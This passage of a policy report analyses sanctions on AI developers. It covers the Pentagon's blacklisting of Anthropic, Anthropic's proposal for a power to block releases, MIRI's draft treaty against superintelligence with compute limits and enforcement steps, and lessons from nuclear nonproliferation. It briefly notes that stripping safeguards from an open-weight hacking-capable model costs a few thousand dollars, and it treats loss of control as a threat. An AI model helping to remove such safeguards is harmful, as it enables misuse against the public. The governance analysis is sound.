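Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this forecast while seeking a court order, and the losses it documented were smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

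The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown during the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her March order had already suspended most of the measures. The September ruling may have increased the cost to Anthropic. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Cautious customers may go further than the law requires, as the Russian firms' partners did when they avoided even minority-owned affiliates.

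There is no public sign that Anthropic has dropped either limit. This failure of coercion is striking because Hegseth's threat had most of the features that seem to help. He made a narrow demand, set a deadline and showed within days that he meant it. But Anthropic had a strong reason to refuse, since it told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it.

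Unlike most sanctioned firms, Anthropic could also expect help from the courts, and it got its first court order within four weeks. Lin inferred that accepting the Pentagon's demand might not have prevented the designation, because officials said in a government filing that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever rights its contract gave it. But they wrote that filing after the dispute had turned hostile. In February, Anthropic had reason to think that agreeing would prevent the designation.

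### Whether other developers changed their terms

Lin wrote that a public example works by "deterring third-party behavior", and that the audience here was presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. It is hard to tell whether the designation deterred them. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Amodei, a competitor, told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". But OpenAI must have been negotiating before the designation, and Hegseth had already said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January order also required the "any lawful use" clause in every new contract, so a supplier could have accepted it just to get the business.

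Trade associations for government contractors told Lin in a brief that their members feared similar treatment. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies said the measures would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI in public. The designation may also have deterred some developers from asking for limits, but nobody can count these cases because a developer that quietly decided not to ask would leave no record.

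Those limits concern what a customer may do with a model. The designation penalises a developer that refuses to supply its model for a particular task because it considers the model too unreliable. It does not penalise safety work in general, since a developer could accept every lawful military use and still test its models thoroughly before release.

In June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models because officials thought their safeguards were too weak. The administration also acted against the company for restricting Claude too much, and the two actions came within four months of each other. Each decision may have made sense to the officials who took it, since a general sees an unreliable supplier as a danger. But a government with the power to blacklist can use it against whatever it considers dangerous, which can include a developer's caution. In the model of a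 developer's choice, this raises p_c, the chance that a careful firm suffers anyway.

### Ordinary law as the alternative

A government has little choice but to use blacklists and trade controls against a foreign developer. At home, it can pass a law that forbids specific conduct, requires inspections and sets penalties. California's SB 53 already imposes safety duties on frontier developers and penalties for violating them. But in June 2026 no federal agency had a general power to block an unsafe release, so the Commerce Department had to improvise with export controls.

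On 10 June, the day after it released Fable 5, Anthropic proposed giving government the power to block AI models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Under the plan, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the government could also fine violators a share of their global revenue, with larger fines for repeat offences. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries, accept independent evaluation, maintain security programmes and report regularly on risks. The plan covers biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI that automates its own research.

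The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's plan.

In the earlier model, a sanction works by raising L, the loss from being caught. A power to block releases instead removes G, the gain from releasing early. The deterrent effect of a fine still depends on how likely it is. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, a fine of 5 percent of revenue would cancel a $2 billion gain only if it were certain. At even odds, the fine would have to be 10 percent. Regular testing makes detection more likely, and a developer that passes published tests has reason to expect that the government will leave it alone.

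#### Objections to Anthropic's proposal

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises several problems with a similar plan from OpenAI that also apply to Anthropic's. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself, so officials would lack a clear test for two of the four risks. The government would also need enough skilled staff to keep up with every release. OpenAI's plan lets a developer go ahead if the evaluators miss their deadline, which makes a weak agency easy to ignore. If releases had to wait for approval instead, an understaffed agency could hold up harmless models for months.

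Established companies might also benefit. Khan compares mandatory evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt smaller firms, but some of them can build dangerous models. Judging by its reported figures for the first half of 2026, Zhipu was probably below both financial thresholds when it published GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. A power over public releases would also do little about a dangerous model that a developer used only internally.

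The designation also supports the objection that officials could use a blocking power to punish a developer they dislike. The phrase "significant risk of catastrophic harm" leaves room for judgement, and the appeals court showed how far judges may defer on national security. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring published tests, written reasons and a hearing before any ban that was not truly urgent. Those requirements would still protect a developer better than the safeguards Anthropic had in February, when the president and Hegseth announced their decisions on social media.

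The United States also cannot enforce its domestic law abroad. It could keep a foreign developer's products off the US market and seize any assets the developer holds there, but it could not send inspectors into a laboratory in Beijing or prevent that laboratory from publishing a model's weights.

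## Sanctions as enforcement in a proposed agreement on superintelligence

An international agreement could reach the foreign laboratories that American law cannot. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods could wipe out humanity, and proposes stopping until it can be done safely, perhaps for decades. The paper concedes that the political will does not yet exist, but it shows what sanctions on AI developers might look like if the United States and China imposed them together.

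### What the agreement would forbid

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere did. The draft therefore limits AI development by its members and also tries to stop non-members from catching up.

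Its main limits concern the number of calculations used to train a model and the number of chips in one place.

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site approve it in writing and it uses only approved techniques |
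| Training run below 10²² | Free |
| More than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place or network | Must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days |

These limits are low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times the training limit to train GPT-4. The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. A technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and check what their owners used them for. Members could keep running the models they already had.

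The draft also bans some research, because better methods could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one. The ban covers work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods of training outside monitored facilities, and the design of better AI chips. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

### What would happen to outsiders and violators

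Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out, under the same presumption of denial that the United States applies to most listed firms. Members would also need authorisation to sell these countries any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw that access too. In a companion essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds import bans on AI services from countries outside the coalition.

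The central provision for firms and people is a do-not-assist rule, which bars members from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing or equipping prohibited research. The MIRI team wants the rule to apply to a member's citizens and companies abroad, so that a researcher who moved to a non-member country would still risk arrest. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, would have gained nothing by changing his nationality if his old and new countries had both been members. In the United States, the ban on publishing would face the same free-speech objections as rules on published code.

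If a member broke the rules, the Executive Council could demand more monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions. Countries would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans against anyone credibly working towards superintelligence, member or not. If these measures failed, countries could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The draft calls these later steps "protective actions" and allows them without prior sanctions in an emergency.

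Under the draft agreement, a country taking a protective action, such as an air strike, would have to state publicly what would end it, and stop once that condition was met. The draft has no such requirement for sanctions. This is a serious gap, because ZTE and Sandvine both changed their conduct when they could see a way to have restrictions lifted.

### How this differs from a national blacklist

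A developer could tell in advance whether a training run would break the rules, because it could calculate whether the run would exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The Entity List criteria, which mention national security and foreign policy, are less definite. Officials also would not have to prove bad intent, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

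However, the offence is training at scale, whether or not the developer is reckless. A developer with excellent safeguards would break the rule by using 10²⁵ calculations, while a careless one using 10²¹ would not. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Support from several governments matters more for sanctions on chips than for sanctions on most goods. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Today, a developer cut off by all three would turn to China, where Huawei makes its own AI chips. If China joined the agreement, the developer would lose that option too.

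Detection would improve most inside the coalition, which would have resident inspectors and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. Inspectors would have no right to enter countries outside it, so members would depend on chip records and spying there. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s but might have quite a hard time finding a cluster of fewer than 100.

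The draft also offers rewards. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical assistance and the cost of monitoring. The MIRI team also proposes paying for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. Western governments did something similar for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

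### One developer outside the coalition

A hypothetical developer in a country that has not joined the agreement could gain $2 billion from a banned training run. As in the earlier illustrations, it has $10 billion to lose. But the agreement denies chips to its whole country, which has already cost it $5 billion of this regardless of its conduct. Only the other $5 billion still depends on what it does. In the table, p_r and p_c are again its chances of being punished if it breaks or respects the limits, respectively, and e is the share of the loss it can evade.

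| Situation | p_r | p_c | e | Loss still at stake | Expected cost | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American listing alone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $10bn | $0.5bn | goes ahead |
| Agreement with good detection | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | $5bn | $2.8bn | refrains |
| Agreement with poor detection | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | $5bn | $0.8bn | goes ahead |

With these invented figures, the agreement deters the developer if the developer thinks its chance of being punished is above 60 percent. The $5 billion it has already lost also gives it a reason to ask its government to join, because membership would restore its chip supply and it would give up only the $2 billion gain.

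No sanction in the table would stop a developer that valued superintelligence at $100 billion, and such a developer would lobby against joining the agreement. The MIRI team expects this lobbying because the firm would collect the profits of success without paying for a catastrophe. To bring the developer's expected gain below $2.8 billion, the coalition would need a more than 97% chance of stopping the project. The draft therefore does not rely on sanctions alone.

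### Certifying countries or threatening sabotage

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a milder design in 2023, with no military stage. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation met agreed standards. Participating governments would refuse imports that contained AI from uncertified countries or depended on it in their supply chain, and could also deny those countries chips. The design would let a careful developer train large models if its government supervised it properly, so it rewards safety more directly than the MIRI draft.

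The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, shows that certification can hurt a country without formal sanctions. A 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund estimated that being on the task force's "grey list" of countries with weak controls reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Listed countries also know what they must do to be removed. Pakistan left the list in 2022 after completing 34 agreed tasks.

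AI would be harder to certify. Customs officers would struggle to tell which goods involved uncertified AI, because so many companies use AI for design, programming or customer service. A careful firm in an uncertified country would also suffer as much as a reckless one, and could do little except press its government to regulate better.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, put more weight on sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a country seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to disrupt the effort, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with attacks on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would also restrict access to chips, mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists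 and rogue states.

Their strategy needs no treaty, since each power would act out of fear of the other. In the model of a developer's choice, it removes the gain from a dangerous project rather than adding a penalty. But without agreed limits, a government may not know which training run its rival would attack, and it has little reason to think that stopping one run will prevent an attack on the next. The MIRI draft keeps the threat of force and adds agreed thresholds and inspections.

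### Whether detection would keep working

A limit on calculations becomes weaker as developers learn to train equally good models with fewer calculations. In the 2026 conference version of the proposal, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, abilities that took 10²⁴ calculations when the draft appeared would take 10²² a little over four years later, an amount the draft lets anyone use without telling the authorities.

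The research ban is meant to slow this progress. If it cut the rate to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same change would take about 11 years. The technical body could also lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, and for longer with the council's approval. But the estimate covers models released up to 2023, so the present pace may be faster, and single discoveries can cause sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the calculations needed by a factor of about seven.

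Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. They accept that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. Trade sanctions would not help against such a group, because it would need nothing the coalition could withhold.

In mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, many of them open-weight. Nobody can recall models that have been published, so the draft aims only to prevent large improvements to them. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing. The House committees estimate that a few thousand dollars' worth would be enough for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, $3,000 buys roughly 2 × 10²¹ calculations, a fifth of the amount that would need approval under the draft.

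The chip limit would not stop people from running such a model either. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. One reason Scher and colleagues give for acting early is that a pause that began after dangerous models existed would also have to control their use, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. Models that are dangerous for hacking may already exist, but the agreement could still prevent the development of GLM-5.3's successors.

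### Whether the major powers would exempt themselves

The Executive Council would act only by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block a finding that it had broken the rules, a joint call for sanctions against it, or a surprise inspection of one of its sites. The head of the technical body could also allow larger training runs for uses he or she considered safe, unless a council member vetoed them, and military data centres could receive less intrusive checks. A small country would reasonably suspect that the rules were stricter for outsiders than for OpenAI or Alibaba.

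Scher and colleagues answer that the two powers would watch each other. Each would verify compliance with its own intelligence services, and inspectors from both would have to approve medium-sized training runs. A member with credible evidence of a violation could also take protective action without waiting for the council, which would review it afterwards.

This might be enough to stop a secret project by the American or Chinese government, but it does not amount to joint sanctions. The United States would have to punish China alone, as it would now, and its dependence on Chinese rare earths would still discourage it from doing so. Scher and colleagues also discuss stronger arrangements, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. Either country could then punish a violation without a council vote, but each would have to trust the other not to use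 its switch for blackmail.

Nuclear diplomacy shows how exemptions spread. India developed nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement meant to limit them to five countries. But in 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded the main nuclear exporters to lift their ban on civilian nuclear trade with it. A powerful ally with a promising AI company could hope for similar treatment.

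### What the nuclear record suggests

North Korea is the hardest case for the proposal. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop it. Under their draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters during that time. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably ignore this requirement, so enforcing it depends on the threat of force.

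Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the United States repeatedly eased sanctions on it when other priorities took precedence. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's uranium enrichment, then resumed aid because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It stopped aid again in 1990, added sanctions after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, and lifted most of them after the September 2001 attacks. Pakistan's leaders had good reason to expect that sanctions would not last.

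These failures are easier to see than the successes. In 1976, South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its reactor financing and their alliance. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, found that after the United States adopted a policy of sanctioning proliferators in the late 1970s, countries that depended on it became much less likely to start weapons programmes. Many of them were also under American military protection and had less need of a bomb, so sanctions may not explain the whole change. Even so, the pattern fits what studies of other sanctions suggest about threats to targets with a lot to lose.

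Most countries with large numbers of AI chips trade heavily with the United States, China or both, so they resemble South Korea more than North Korea. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years. A country cut off from new chips would fall further behind each year unless its researchers found ways to do without them.

The promise of sanctions relief was also hard to keep. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from many sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. A country deciding whether to give up its AI programme would have to consider whether the next American president would honour the agreement.

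#### The suppliers of the Khan network

The record on suppliers is worse. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took uranium centrifuge designs from his job in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through businessmen and workshops in countries including Switzerland, Germany, South Africa, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

The people in Khan's network had little to fear. A Dutch court convicted Henk Slebos, one of Khan's suppliers, of an illegal export in 1985, but he stayed in the trade and was convicted again 20 years later. The seizure of centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya in October 2003 broke up the network. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. The United States sanctioned 13 people and three companies tied to the network only in January 2009, far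 too late to deter them.

An AI network would have trouble copying Khan's method for hardware. His suppliers could have centrifuge parts made in an ordinary precision workshop, and the Malaysian factory said it did not know what its parts were for, but no workshop can make an H100. Model weights and training methods, however, are easier to pass on than centrifuges, because a buyer needs only a copy of the files. Sanctions on middlemen are therefore most promising for chips, if governments impose them while the trade is still going on. The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed 17 months after inspecting it, which is quicker than five years but still long enough for a large training run.

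### How close the United States and China are to joint enforcement

The U.S. and Chinese governments were talking about AI in late 2026 but had not publicly agreed on anything enforceable. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the White House that week, President Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

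The summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments described the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging "views on risks and benefits" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Analysts told ABC News that the countries face a shared risk but that competition looms (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

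On 19 November, at their third summit of the year, Trump and Xi agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump gave no details. He said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

The path that Scher and colleagues sketch to their agreement gives a rough measure of this progress. It begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders. The second stage adds secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. After that, the countries would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and a treaty with sanctions would come last. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but neither government has publicly promised to disclose its most dangerous systems or announce its training runs.

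The United States also tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China just before the November summit. The draft agreement would require it to do nearly the opposite, because members could normally buy AI chips from one another. A president would have to persuade Congress that inspectors could keep those chips away from the Chinese military and out of banned training runs, and China would have to let the inspectors in.

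Governments may find it easier to agree on joint action against criminals and smugglers. After the Khan network came to light, the Security Council, including China, voted unanimously to require every country to outlaw the supply of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists and other private groups. A similar rule on chips and unpublished model weights would not stop American and Chinese developers from racing each other, but it would give both governments a reason to punish the same middlemen.
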